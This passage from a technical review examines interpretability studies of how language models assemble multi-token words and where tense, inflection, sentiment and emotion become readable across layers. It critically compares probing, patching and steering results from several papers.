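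Three attention heads account for most of the effect, but their output has an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the embedding of the intact word. Attention seems to bring a weak signal about "po" to the position of "or", where the MLP combines it with what is already there. When Busigin and Pinter removed the output of the second block's MLP at that position, similarity to the intact word fell from 0.95 to 0.78. Removing the first block's MLP was about as damaging, so both blocks contribute, even when a word is split into only two fragments.

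In longer words, the middle fragments pass along information from the first fragment. Busigin and Pinter replaced the vectors at all the middle positions of a successful split with those from the failed one. The middle tokens were the same in both words, so their vectors could differ only in what they had picked up from the first fragment. At layer 3, the replacement lowered canonicity by 9% in three-token words and by 21% in five-token words.

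### Does the MLP look words up?

Kaplan and colleagues also found that attention first collects the fragments and the MLPs then produce the word, but they describe the second step as retrieving the word from a lexicon stored in the MLP weights. To test this, they split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the MLP outputs that most resembled the intact word's embedding. The share of words they could recover from the last fragment fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random MLP outputs made almost no difference.

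This test is partly circular, because it removes vectors that resemble a word's embedding and then checks whether the result resembles that embedding. The test with capital cities avoids this problem. With each country's name split in two, Llama-2 named the correct capital for 88% of countries. Removing random MLP outputs reduced accuracy to 74%, while removing the outputs that matched the country's name reduced it to 41%. The model therefore relies on these outputs to answer, though the result doesn't show how the MLPs compute them.

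Busigin and Pinter argue that the second block's MLP does not retrieve words from a table. If it did, they reason, the word should appear suddenly when the MLP's output is scaled past some threshold. They gradually raised the scaling factor from 0 to 4, and canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at 0 to 0.95 at 1, the normal value, then declined.

That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Scaling an output shows how the later layers respond to more or less of it. Even if the vector came from a lookup table, half of it would still move the result part of the way towards the word, which could produce the same smooth curve. A better test would vary the signal from attention and check whether the MLP's output changes gradually or switches from one word to another.

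The two accounts also differ less than they appear to. Kaplan and colleagues describe a "soft" lexicon that combines several vectors to form a word, possibly in more than one layer, and they say it is not a key-value dictionary. Both studies support the view that attention and the MLPs have different roles, but neither establishes how the MLPs store information about words.

### Which fragments attend to each other

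For attention to bring the right fragments together, a head has to give a high score to a fragment that belongs to the same word. Kamoda and colleagues showed that one can see part of this preference in the weights of GPT-2 without running the model on any text. With $e$ for a token's embedding and $p$ for its position vector, the score that a first-block head gives to position $j$ from position $i$ is

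$$s_{ij} = \frac{(e_i+p_i)\,W\,(e_j+p_j)^\top}{\sigma_i\sigma_j} + \frac{b\,(e_j+p_j)^\top}{\sigma_j}.$$

$W$ combines the head's query and key matrices, $b$ comes from its bias terms, and each $\sigma$ is the factor by which the model rescales a vector before attention. Multiplying out the brackets gives six terms. One of them, $e_i W e_j^\top$ divided by the two $\sigma$ factors, depends almost entirely on the two tokens, so Kamoda and colleagues could calculate it for every pair in the vocabulary.

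In one attention head, "sap" had the highest of 50,257 scores for the fragment "iens", forming "sapiens", and "Al" had the second highest, forming "Aliens". The same head gave high scores to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" for "Jackson". It ranked tokens that often come before a given token in web text above other tokens with an average AUC of 0.88. The terms that contain only position vectors give higher scores to nearby tokens. Combined with the token scores, they direct attention to fragments that are both close and likely to belong to the same word.

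A preference in the first block doesn't mean that the model finishes the word there. Kamoda and colleagues studied the 12-block GPT-2, but in two larger versions, Busigin and Pinter found that patching the whole vector at the last fragment after the second block closed only 2.3% of the gap. Kamoda and colleagues also point out that the weights don't show how the model avoids merging neighbouring words that are already complete.

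### How many layers assembly takes

Busigin and Pinter repeated the patching in twelve models and found the same two steps in all of them, but at different depths. They looked for the first layer at which copying the whole vector at the last fragment closes at least 80% of the gap. By their count, this takes 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary position encoding, which rotates the vectors inside attention, and 5 to 10 in models that learn a separate vector for each position. These are the results for each group by word length, with one added to their layer numbers:

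| Position encoding | Models | Two fragments | Three fragments | Four fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary (such as Llama-2 and Pythia) | 6 | layers 2–4 | layers 3–6 | layers 6–7 |
| ALiBi, a penalty on distance (BLOOM) | 1 | layer 6 | layer 11 | layer 18 |
| Learned vectors (such as GPT-2 and OPT) | 5 | layers 6–11 | layers 9–15 | layers 12–18 |

Size, depth, tokeniser and training data don't separate the groups. GPT-J and GPT-Neo share a tokeniser and a training corpus, but GPT-J, which uses rotary encoding, reaches the threshold for two fragments at layer 2, while GPT-Neo, which uses learned positions, reaches it at layer 6. Busigin and Pinter suspect that rotary encoding lets a head pick out the previous token directly, whereas a model with learned positions must first compute which token that is. They haven't tested this explanation, and twelve models are too few to rule out other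 differences between the groups as the cause.

For Llama-2-7B, the threshold falls at layer 3, but Kaplan and colleagues found the closest match to the intact word's embedding at layer 15. The studies measure different things. A patch at layer 3 succeeds if the vector contains enough information for the remaining layers to finish the word, while Kaplan and colleagues measured when the vector itself resembles a row of the embedding table.

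A linear probe on an early layer can also predict whether assembly will succeed. Busigin and Pinter used the difference between the average layer 3 vectors of two groups, the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest. In Llama-2-7B, the probe ranked successful splits above failed ones with an AUC of 0.94 for words in isolation and 0.97 for words in sentences. Across all twelve models, the AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for words in isolation and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences. Leaving out the middle three fifths makes the task easier. The test words were new to the probe, but their fragments may have appeared in its training data, so it may partly have learned that endings such as a lone "d" tend to fail.

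An extreme case is text in which every character is a separate token. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave three models multiple-choice questions split this way. At each layer, they measured what share of the original tokens appeared among the five vocabulary items closest to the vector at any position. At the best layer, the share was 96% to 97% for Gemma-2-9B, 56% to 71% for Llama-3.2-3B and 51% to 55% for Qwen2.5-7B. This measure is lenient because it counts a token even if it appears only at a position outside its own word.

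When Yang and colleagues stopped the characters of a word from attending to each other in the first five layers, every model recovered fewer words. But Gemma recovered most tokens early, while Llama recovered about a quarter early and most of the rest past the middle of the network. Removing the recovered words from Llama's vectors in the early layers greatly reduced its accuracy on the questions. Removing them after this second rise in recovery made little difference, so most of the words that became readable late were not needed for the answer.

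### Early rises in probe scores

A probe's score can rise over the first few layers because the model is combining each word's fragments, even when the rest of the sentence adds nothing. Suppose a probe for pleasantness reads each word at its last token, and the tokeniser splits "abhorrent" so that the last token is "rent". At layer 0, the probe receives only the embedding of "rent". A few layers later, it may receive a vector for "abhorrent" and classify the word correctly.

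Comparing the score with that of the input mean can't rule out that the early rise comes from assembling tokens into words. A more direct check is to plot separate curves for single-token and multi-token words. If only the multi-token curve rises early, assembly is the likely cause. If both rise equally, the cause is probably something else, such as context. The position encoding also matters when interpreting the layer of the rise. Layer 10 is late for assembling a two-token word in Llama-2, but may not be late in a model with learned positions.

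Researchers can't correct for assembly by subtracting a fixed number of layers. Busigin and Pinter tested only English words that also exist as a single token, because their method needs an intact version for comparison. Names such as "Ouagadougou", rare words and technical terms depend on assembly the most, but they usually have no single-token version. Experiments by Kaplan and colleagues and by Feucht and colleagues do cover such words and suggest that the early layers assemble many of them, but they don't establish that this happens through the same two steps or takes the same number of layers.

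## Word identity and tense

"Tense" can mean the form of a verb or the time a sentence is about. "Walked" is a past form and usually describes the past. But the present form in "The train leaves tomorrow" and the past form in "If he came tomorrow" both describe the future. "Put" has the same form in the past and the present, so "They put it away" doesn't show on its own which form the verb is or what time the sentence is about.

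The embedding table can hold what is true of a word in every sentence, so the form of a verb should often be readable at layer 0. The time should depend more on other words. This is what one would expect from a probe on the verb's own embedding and from a probe on the input mean:

| Sentence | Form, from the verb | Time, from the verb | Time, from the input mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| She walked home | yes | usually | usually |
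| They put it away | no | no | no |
| She will walk home | no, "walk" may be a noun | no | yes, from "will" |
| The train leaves tomorrow | partly, "leaves" may be a noun | no | if "tomorrow" outweighs "leaves" |
| If he came tomorrow | yes | no, "came" suggests the past | if "tomorrow" outweighs "came" |

Sentences with two verbs are a further problem for the input mean because it ignores word order. "The man who left says hello" and "The man who says hello left" have the same input mean, but the main verb is in the present tense in the first and the past tense in the second.

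### Word identity fades while inflection stays readable

The broadest evidence on verb forms comes from Li and Subramani, who probed for two properties of a word in a sentence. One was its lemma, the dictionary form that "walk", "walks" and "walked" share. The other was its inflection, such as past, plural or comparative. The final version of their study covers 25 models and six languages. The English data contain 54,816 words, with 7,848 lemmas and eight inflection labels. These are some of the accuracies of the linear probes on English, by relative depth:

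| Model | Property | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Lemma | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| BERT-base | Inflection | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Lemma | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Inflection | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Lemma | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Inflection | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

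Across the 20 models tested on English, lemma accuracy starts between 0.83 and 0.98 and ends between 0.31 and 0.79. Inflection accuracy stays between about 0.90 and 0.98 at all five depths measured. The decline for lemmas isn't always steady. In Gemma-2-2B, lemma accuracy falls to 0.69 halfway through the network, then rises back to 0.79 by three quarters of the way through.

Inflection covers much more than tense. Only 31% of the words are verbs and 10% have the past label, while a probe that always answered "singular noun" would be right 36% of the time. Accuracy on past forms alone is still high, averaging 0.94 to 0.97 across the layers. Accuracy is lowest for comparatives and superlatives, dropping to 0.63 in one model, even though many have regular endings. They make up only about 1% of the data, so the probe has few examples to learn from.

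### What the last fragment gives away

Li and Subramani don't define 0% depth, but the scores suggest that it is the bare embedding layer. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B share a tokeniser but have different weights. At 0%, their lemma accuracies are within 0.001 of each other in all five non-English languages, but by 25% they differ by as much as 0.09. This is expected if the probe at 0% received only one token's embedding, because it could then learn little more than which lemma usually goes with each token, and that is the same for both models. The English scores don't match (0.85 and 0.92), so the evidence is good but incomplete.

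When the tokeniser splits a word, the probe reads the vector at the last fragment. If "walked" becomes "walk" and "ed", the embedding of "ed" reveals the past tense but not the verb. The results for Qwen2.5-7B show the consequences:

| Language | Lemma, 0% | Lemma, 25% | Lemma, 100% | Inflection, 0% | Inflection, 25% | Inflection, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
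| Chinese | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| French | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| German | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Russian | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Turkish | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

In Russian, a word's last fragment alone predicts the inflection of 85% of words but the lemma of only 32%. Lemma accuracy reaches 96% by a quarter of the way through the network, probably because the early layers have assembled the fragments. So the finding that word identity is easiest to read early doesn't extend to layer 0 in every language.

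Assembling words from their pieces probably also explains much of the early rise in inflection accuracy. The study includes small models called Goldfish, each trained on a single language. A tokeniser built for one language usually leaves more of its words intact. In French, German, Russian and Turkish, the Goldfish models' inflection accuracy starts at 0.91 to 0.93 and rises by only 0.02 to 0.04 in the first quarter of the network.

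Analogies gave a similar result at the embedding layer. Li and Subramani computed sums such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman" and checked how close they came to "queen". Using a single vector for the whole word worked much better than averaging the vectors of its fragments, so averaging can hide regularities that the embedding table contains.

### Recognising a word or recognising its tense

High accuracy at layer 0 doesn't prove that the embedding table has a general feature for the past tense. The same word could appear in both the training and the test data, so the probe may have memorised each word's label. Li and Subramani checked for this with Hewitt and Liang's control task, which uses arbitrary labels. Subtracting their selectivity from the accuracy gives the score on the arbitrary labels:

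| Model | Depth | Real inflections | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0% | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| BERT-base | 100% | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0% | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 100% | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

At layer 0 of Pythia, a probe can learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real inflections, so its selectivity (the gap between the two accuracies) is low. Pythia's vectors have 4,096 numbers and BERT-base's have 768, which gives a probe on Pythia far more weights for memorising words. Its accuracy therefore can't show whether it relied on a feature for tense, though the embedding table may still contain one.

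Selectivity rises with depth mainly because the score on arbitrary labels falls, while the score on real inflections barely changes. This rise is therefore not evidence that the later layers add information about tense. Individual words become harder to recognise in those layers, as the lemma scores also show, but their inflection stays readable.

Changes during training support this reading. Li and Subramani probed versions of Pythia saved during training, starting with the first step, when the weights were still almost random. Inflection accuracy was high throughout, so much of it must come from recognising words. Lemma accuracy fell as training continued, which suggests that the model learns to make word identity less prominent.

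Russian offers better evidence that layer 0 contains inflection in a general form. At 0% depth in Qwen2.5-7B, the probe scores 0.85 on real inflections and 0.33 on arbitrary labels. The last fragment of a Russian word often doesn't identify the word, so there is little to memorise, but many words share the same endings. Grindrod and Grindrod found clusters of words with the same ending in RoBERTa's embedding table, which suggests the same for whole words in English.

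### Linear and non-linear probes

Li and Subramani also trained an MLP with 64 hidden units to find out whether some of the information was in a non-linear form. An earlier version of their study compared the accuracies of the two probes and concluded that lemmas become increasingly non-linear with depth. The final version compares selectivity instead:

$$\text{gap}_l = \text{selectivity}^{\text{MLP}}_l - \text{selectivity}^{\text{linear}}_l.$$

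Halfway through BERT-base, the MLP identifies 81% of lemmas and the linear probe 67%. The MLP also scores higher on arbitrary labels, at 74% against 53%. Its lead is 14 points on lemmas and 21 points on arbitrary labels, so the gap is −0.07. Most of the gaps are negative or close to zero for both lemmas and inflection, which means that the MLP's extra accuracy probably comes from memorisation.

An MLP of this size isn't strictly more powerful than a linear probe, because it has to compress each vector to 64 numbers before choosing among thousands of lemmas, whereas the linear probe can use the full vector. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the MLP gets 57% of lemmas right, compared with 75% for the linear probe.

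Turkish is the exception, with positive gaps for lemmas in several models. Li and Subramani take this as a sign that an MLP can extract additional information in Turkish. However, halfway through Qwen2.5-7B, the MLP is much less accurate than the linear probe, at 64% against 88%. Its selectivity is higher only because it trails the linear probe by even more on arbitrary labels, at 51% against 88%. Turkish also has the smallest dataset, with 20,881 words. The positive gap is therefore weak evidence that models store Turkish lemmas in a non-linear form.

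### Steering the probe

To test whether inflection can be manipulated, Li and Subramani built a steering vector for each inflection $i$ from the average vectors $\mu$ of the classes in the set $C$:

$$s_i = \mu_i - \frac{\lambda}{|C|-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\mu_j.$$

Li and Subramani added the steering vector to the vectors of 1,000 test words, with $\lambda$ between 1 and 100, and checked whether the linear probe changed its prediction. In most models, the prediction changed for 98% to 100% of the words at every depth, but in DeBERTa-v3-large the effect dropped suddenly about three quarters of the way through the layers. They also report weaker steering in the middle layers of models that compress their vectors into very few dimensions there, even though probe accuracy stays high.

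Adding a large vector that points towards the past-tense examples will almost certainly make a linear probe predict "past". The experiment shows that the classes lie in consistent directions, but not that the model would produce a different verb. Li and Subramani acknowledge that they measured the probe's predictions, not the model's output.

### The tense of a whole sentence

A sentence-level test must handle verb forms that span several words, such as "will have been driving". In 2018, Conneau and colleagues published an influential set of probing tasks, one of which tests the tense of the main clause. The probe receives one vector for the sentence and classifies the main verb as past or present. The labels follow the verb's form, so "The train leaves tomorrow" counts as present.

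In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) went beyond this two-way choice by probing Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for three tenses (past, present and future) and four aspects. Aspect describes how an event unfolds, such as whether it is ongoing ("is driving") or completed ("has driven"). They trained the probes on sentences from an annotated newspaper corpus and from GPT-4o, then tested them on 281 sentences from a separate benchmark.

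The probes already reached F1 scores above 0.90 at the embedding layer. F1 combines the share of a class's members that a probe identifies with the share of its predictions for that class that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. At the best layer, the scores were 1.0 for tense, 0.98 for aspect, and 0.92 to 0.93 for the twelve tense-aspect combinations, which improved most with depth.

These probes read the sum of all the token vectors, divided by the square root of their number:

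$$h = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i.$$

This is the input mean multiplied by $\sqrt{n}$, so at layer 0 it contains no information about word order. Identifying the tense of an English sentence with only one verb rarely requires word order. "Will" marks the future wherever it appears, and "had", "been" and "driving" together identify the past perfect progressive. Klerings and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of tense and aspect go beyond surface patterns, but the layer-0 scores don't support this, because a list of the words in each sentence would probably be enough to identify its tense and aspect.

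Their data are also limited to sentences with one verb and one unambiguous combination of tense and aspect, which excludes harder cases such as "The man who left says hello" and "They put it away". The result therefore confirms that the input mean can supply tense in simple sentences, but it does not show how many layers a model needs to find the main verb among several.

Klerings and colleagues steered tense by adding a tense direction to the vector at the last position each time the model produced a token. When they asked for a random sentence, steering gave the intended tense without breaking the text in 94% of cases for Llama and 96% for Qwen. The figures for aspect were 66% and 51%. Steering tense worked best much deeper in the network, at layers 11 to 13 of 32 in Llama and 20 to 24 of 28 in Qwen. These depths are compatible with the early probe scores because the probe reads the tense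 of an existing sentence, while steering affects a verb that the model has yet to write.

The intervention often changed more than the tense. For example, steering Llama towards the present replaced a sentence about a sunset with one about a 25-year-old vegetarian. In a few examples where the model had to repeat a sentence, changing the prompt's vectors worked only if the intervention covered every token of the verb. For "It is snowing", changing only the last verb token's vector had no effect, apparently because the other tokens still supplied the original tense.

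### When form and time disagree

Klerings and colleagues give "Tomorrow I leave for Paris" as an example of a present form that refers to the future, and they leave the study of time independent of verb form to later research. They note that tense and aspect are only two of six known ways languages express time. A probe that labels "he was" correctly may therefore have learned nothing about time words such as "yesterday".

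A better test would be to train a probe on sentences where the verb form and the time agree, such as "I left yesterday", and test it on sentences where they conflict. Another would be to train a probe on verb forms alone and test it on languages that express time with adverbs. If either probe succeeded only after several blocks, that would suggest the model had combined the separate cues into a common representation of time.

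In a decoder, such a probe also can't rely on the vector at "leaves" in "The train leaves tomorrow", because that vector contains no information from "tomorrow", which comes later. It has to use the vector at a later token or an average that includes later tokens.

There is therefore good evidence that tense is available from the start when the verb's token or a distinctive ending reveals it. The claim also holds for simple English sentences if the probe reads every token. It fails at the position of an ambiguous verb such as "put", and for sentences where word order determines which verb is the main one. Layer 0 can also supply cues to the time a sentence is about, such as "tomorrow", but these experiments don't establish at which layer a model reconciles them with the verb.

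## Sentiment and emotion

Studies of sentiment and emotion measure at least three different things. Valence is how pleasant people find a word. Sentiment is the attitude a statement expresses, such as whether a review is favourable. Emotion is what a person feels, whether that person is the writer or a character. "My sister was delighted that I lost" contains a high-valence word, "delighted", and a happy character, but its writer is probably unhappy.

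The clusters of positive and negative adjectives in RoBERTa's embedding table showed that an embedding table can store valence. Sentiment and emotion depend on the whole text, but they usually match the valence of its words, so a probe can score well on an ordinary dataset just by detecting pleasant and unpleasant words.

### Hard cases for averaged word vectors

Some texts separate the words from the message, and they show what a linear probe on the input mean can and can't do:

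| Text | Difficulty | Can the input mean settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| The film was not bad | "not" reverses "bad" | not reliably |
| It was slow but good / It was good but slow | same words, different verdict | no, the means are identical |
| Great, another delay | irony | if "delay" outweighs "great" |
| Passing of my mother | no emotion word | usually, from words associated with grief |
| I spent 5 hours baking a cake yesterday | the writer was furious, but the text leaves out why | no, and neither can any layer |

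The last two texts come from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations about situations in which people felt a given emotion. *From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) quotes them as examples. The first is easier to classify than it looks, since Barenholtz's static vectors could often classify stories that don't name the emotion. The cake sentence limits the accuracy any method can reach, because the text doesn't reveal which emotion the person felt.

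Irony can have the same problem. "Great, another email from Sam" may be sincere or sarcastic, and only someone who knows the writer can tell. None of the layer studies discussed here tests irony separately, so they don't show where in the network a model resolves it.

Gagne and Dayan (2023), in *The Inner Sentiments of a Thought*, give direct evidence that "but" affects the sentiment information in a model's vectors. They ran 2 million Reddit sentences through GPT-2 and trained small models to predict, from the hidden state at each token, how positively other language models would rate the finished sentence. At "but", the prediction often switched between positive and negative, in a direction that depended on the earlier words. A static vector for "but" couldn't produce opposite predictions, so the hidden state must contain information from those words, though the result doesn't show which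 layer added it.

### How much of an emotion score needs the network

Bollepally and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between a network's layers and its input embeddings. They ran 4,000 descriptions of situations, 400 for each of ten emotions, through Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They averaged each description's token vectors at the embedding layer and after each of the 28 blocks, then trained a linear probe on the averages from each layer. They chose layer 11 by cross-validation on the training data and scored its probe once on 800 other descriptions, so the choice of layer didn't inflate the result.

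| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | Share of layer 11's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|
| None (chance) | 10.0% | 0% |
| Layer vectors, trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% | 1% |
| Word counts | 54.6% | 83% |
| Embedding layer, input mean | 54.5% | 83% |
| Layer 11, average of all tokens | 63.6% | 100% |

The last column divides each gain over chance by the gain at layer 11. For the embedding layer, this is

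$$\frac{54.5 - 10}{63.6 - 10} = 0.83.$$

The word counts use TF-IDF weighting, which gives less weight to words that occur in many texts. They account for 83% of the above-chance score without a language model. The blocks add 9.1 points, or about 73 of the 800 test descriptions. The standard error of that difference is about 2.4 points if the two scores are treated as independent, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

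These percentages hide large differences between emotions. Bollepally and colleagues also trained probes to tell two emotions apart, where guessing gives 50%:

| Pair | Word counts | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid / terrified | 61.4% | 60.3% |
| Angry / furious | 57.2% | 60.9% |
| Devastated / sad | 66.7% | 75.5% |
| Sad / hopeful | 88.1% | 97.5% |
| Furious / grateful | 87.5% | 98.0% |

The network removes most of the remaining errors in telling opposite emotions apart. For furious and grateful, the error rate falls from 12.5% to 2%. The network barely helps with near-synonyms, which people may not use consistently.

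The near-synonyms also keep the ceiling, the highest achievable accuracy, well below 100%. If the hidden-state scores on the first three pairs are the best possible, a classifier that makes no other mistakes would have a ten-way accuracy of about 79%. The blocks would then have closed 37% of the gap between the embedding layer and the ceiling, compared with 20% if the ceiling were 100%. The true ceiling is unknown, but the blocks probably contribute more than their 17% share of the above-chance score suggests.

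### Film reviews and tweets

*LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) compared sentiment with emotion in three Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The sentiment data were three sets of positive and negative film reviews, and the emotion data were tweets labelled as joy, sadness, anger, fear, love or surprise. The paper tested twelve types of classifier and six ways of combining the token vectors, one of which joined the average, maximum and minimum of each vector component across all tokens.

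They concluded that sentiment is easiest to detect in the middle layers and emotion in the early ones. These are the best layers and accuracies for the tweets and for SST-2, one of the sets of reviews. Their layer 0 is the output of the first block, so the layer numbers here are one higher than theirs:

| Model | SST-2, last token | SST-2, best method | Tweets, last token | Tweets, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
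| 1B (16 blocks) | layer 9, 0.935 | layer 11, 0.945 | layer 8, 0.683 | layer 2, 0.788 |
| 3B (28 blocks) | layer 14, 0.952 | layer 6, 0.959 | layer 5, 0.694 | layer 2, 0.822 |
| 8B (32 blocks) | layer 15, 0.953 | layer 4, 0.961 | layer 5, 0.689 | layer 1, 0.869 |

The conclusion about sentiment holds for the last token. When the classifier used the combined vectors from every token, the best layer in the two larger models moved into the first quarter of the network. That shift means little, because the 8B model's accuracy was 0.9605 at layer 4 and 0.9599 at layer 15, a difference of one review out of 1,821.

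For tweets, the best layer is early in the larger models with either method, but reading all the tokens raises the 8B model's accuracy by 18 points. After one block, most of this information is probably still about individual words, and taking the maximum across tokens can pick up a single strongly emotional word anywhere in the tweet. Di Palma and colleagues don't report a score for the embedding layer, which would show how much the first block adds.

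When asked to name the emotion, the 8B model was right for 45% of the tweets, or 56% when told to reason step by step, compared with 87% for the best probe. But the probe learned how this dataset's labels distinguish joy from love from 6,000 labelled tweets, while the model had at most a few examples, so the gap doesn't show that the model recognises emotions it fails to report.

### When the prompt asks for an emotion

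*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2025) located emotion in the middle layers of ten models. The data were short descriptions of events, such as "A housemate came at me with a knife". The writer of each description had chosen one of 13 labels for their own feelings. Readers identified the writer's label only about half the time.

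Each prompt contained two solved examples, then the description, then "Answer:". The probes read the last token. In the 16-block Llama 3.2 1B, the linear probe's accuracy rose until about layer 10 and hardly changed afterwards. A small non-linear probe was considerably more accurate in the early layers but peaked at about the same depth.

Probes score high in the last layers partly because of how Tak and colleagues selected their examples. They kept only descriptions for which the model's answer matched the writer's label. The model computes its answer by multiplying the final vector by an output matrix and taking the largest value. This procedure is a linear classifier, so some linear probe must label every selected example correctly at the final layer. The more informative result is that probe scores level off six layers before the end.

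Tak and colleagues used activation patching to find out which layers the model's answer depends on. They copied activations at the last token from a run on a description of one emotion into a run on a description of another, and counted how often the answer changed to the first emotion. Copying the residual stream had no effect in the early layers but changed the answer most of the time from about layer 10 onward. Copying only the attention outputs worked mainly around layers 9 to 11, and copying only the MLP outputs worked slightly later.

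Removing activations gave a matching result. Replacing the attention outputs around layer 10 with zeros or random numbers reduced accuracy the most. Removing attention in later layers had little effect on the answer, even when it was removed at every position. A control task used the same format but asked for the first word of each description, and there the final layers mattered most.

These experiments locate the step that moves information about the emotion to the position where the model will answer, not the layer where the description acquires an emotional meaning. Attention can only copy information already present at other positions, so by layer 9 the description's tokens must hold much of the information needed for the answer. A probe that reads every token can therefore peak early even if one that reads only the last token peaks in the middle layers.

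Tak and colleagues also changed the answers indirectly, drawing on appraisal theory, a psychological account in which emotions result from how people evaluate a situation. Guilt, for instance, goes with feeling responsible for something bad, and anger with holding someone else responsible. For each appraisal $a$, such as pleasantness or another person's responsibility, they trained a linear regression and took its weights $v_a$ as a direction. They then removed whatever the other appraisals' directions could account for, and added the result to the residual stream $x$:

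$$z_a = (I - P_{-a})\,v_a, \qquad x \leftarrow x + \beta\,\frac{z_a}{\lVert z_a\rVert}.$$

$P_{-a}$ projects onto the space spanned by the other appraisals, and $\beta$ sets the strength and sign of the change. At layer 9, raising pleasantness made the model answer "joy" and "pride" more often. Raising another person's responsibility produced more "anger" answers, and lowering it produced more "guilt" answers. Raising pleasantness while lowering the other person's responsibility produced pride without joy.

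The same changes had implausible effects in early layers and weak ones in late layers. The results show that these directions can influence the answer in ways the theory predicts, but Tak and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the model normally works out an emotion from appraisals.

### A chance score at layer 0

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, used a much larger dataset of about 400,000 Reddit-style texts in seven classes: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. They probed the last token at five depths with an MLP:

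| Depth | Llama 3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.144 | 0.143 |
| 25% | 0.736 | 0.636 |
| 50% | 0.776 | 0.721 |
| 75% | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| 100% | 0.767 | 0.788 |

At layer 0, a last-token probe reads only the final token's embedding, so it can't measure how much emotional information the input holds before the model combines words. Zhang and Zhong treat their score at 0% depth as that measure. The score exactly matches chance (0.143). A chat template would explain this, because all inputs would then end with the same token. Bollepally and colleagues averaged all tokens instead and found a score more than five times chance at layer 0 in a model of the same size and family.

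With only five depths, the location of each peak is also approximate. Llama's peak could lie anywhere between 25% and 75% depth, and its last three scores are within a point of each other.

The results are also uncertain because a Qwen3 model assigned the labels and rewrote or generated many of the texts, including 77% of those for fear. A probe may have partly learned how that model writes when prompted to express fear.

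### The same tweets with two different peaks

*A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models* (Maheswaran and Desarkar, 2026) investigates why Di Palma and colleagues found emotion in the early layers while Tak and colleagues found it in the middle layers. Maheswaran and Desarkar suspected that the prompts and datasets caused the difference, so they ran several datasets through the same models with different prompts and always probed the last token.

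These are some of their results for the 32-block Llama-3.1-8B with six emotions. "Events" are descriptions from the collection that Tak and colleagues used, and "written scenes" are texts that a language model wrote to evoke an emotion without naming it. In the solved-examples condition, the prompt ends with "Answer:". Their layer 0 already scores above chance there, so it must come after a block, and the numbers here are again one higher:

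| Texts | Prompt | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 16 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | text only | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Tweets | asks for the emotion | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Events | text only | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Events | solved examples | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Events, emotion words masked | text only | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Events, emotion words masked | solved examples | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
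| Written scenes | text only | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

For tweets without a question, accuracy peaks at 0.57 between layers 4 and 8. When a question precedes the same tweets, accuracy reaches 0.81 at layers 26 to 28. Maheswaran and Desarkar attribute the difference to the decoder preparing its next token at the last position. If that token should name an emotion, the later layers keep and strengthen the emotion information. Otherwise, they can replace it with whatever helps to continue the tweet.

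Asking for the emotion isn't always enough, however. Accuracy on the tweets never exceeded 0.58 when a longer instruction asked the model to infer the main emotion from the overall tone. This instruction served as a control, to rule out prompt length as the reason solved examples help. The result also shows that the wording of the request matters, though the experiment doesn't explain why.

Masking the emotion words lowers the scores for events by 5 to 9 points at layer 16, so most of the decodable information doesn't come from those words. The probe also reaches 0.89 by layer 4 on the written scenes, which contain no emotion words. Neither result shows how much could be decoded from the remaining vocabulary alone, because the comparison doesn't include word counts or the embedding layer.

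On another dataset, of emotions in conversation, the probe scores a perfect 1.00 from layer 17 onward in the 8B model but never above 0.71 in the 1B model. A perfect score on this task is hard to believe. The probe may have recognised conversations that appeared in both the training and test data.

### Complex scenarios

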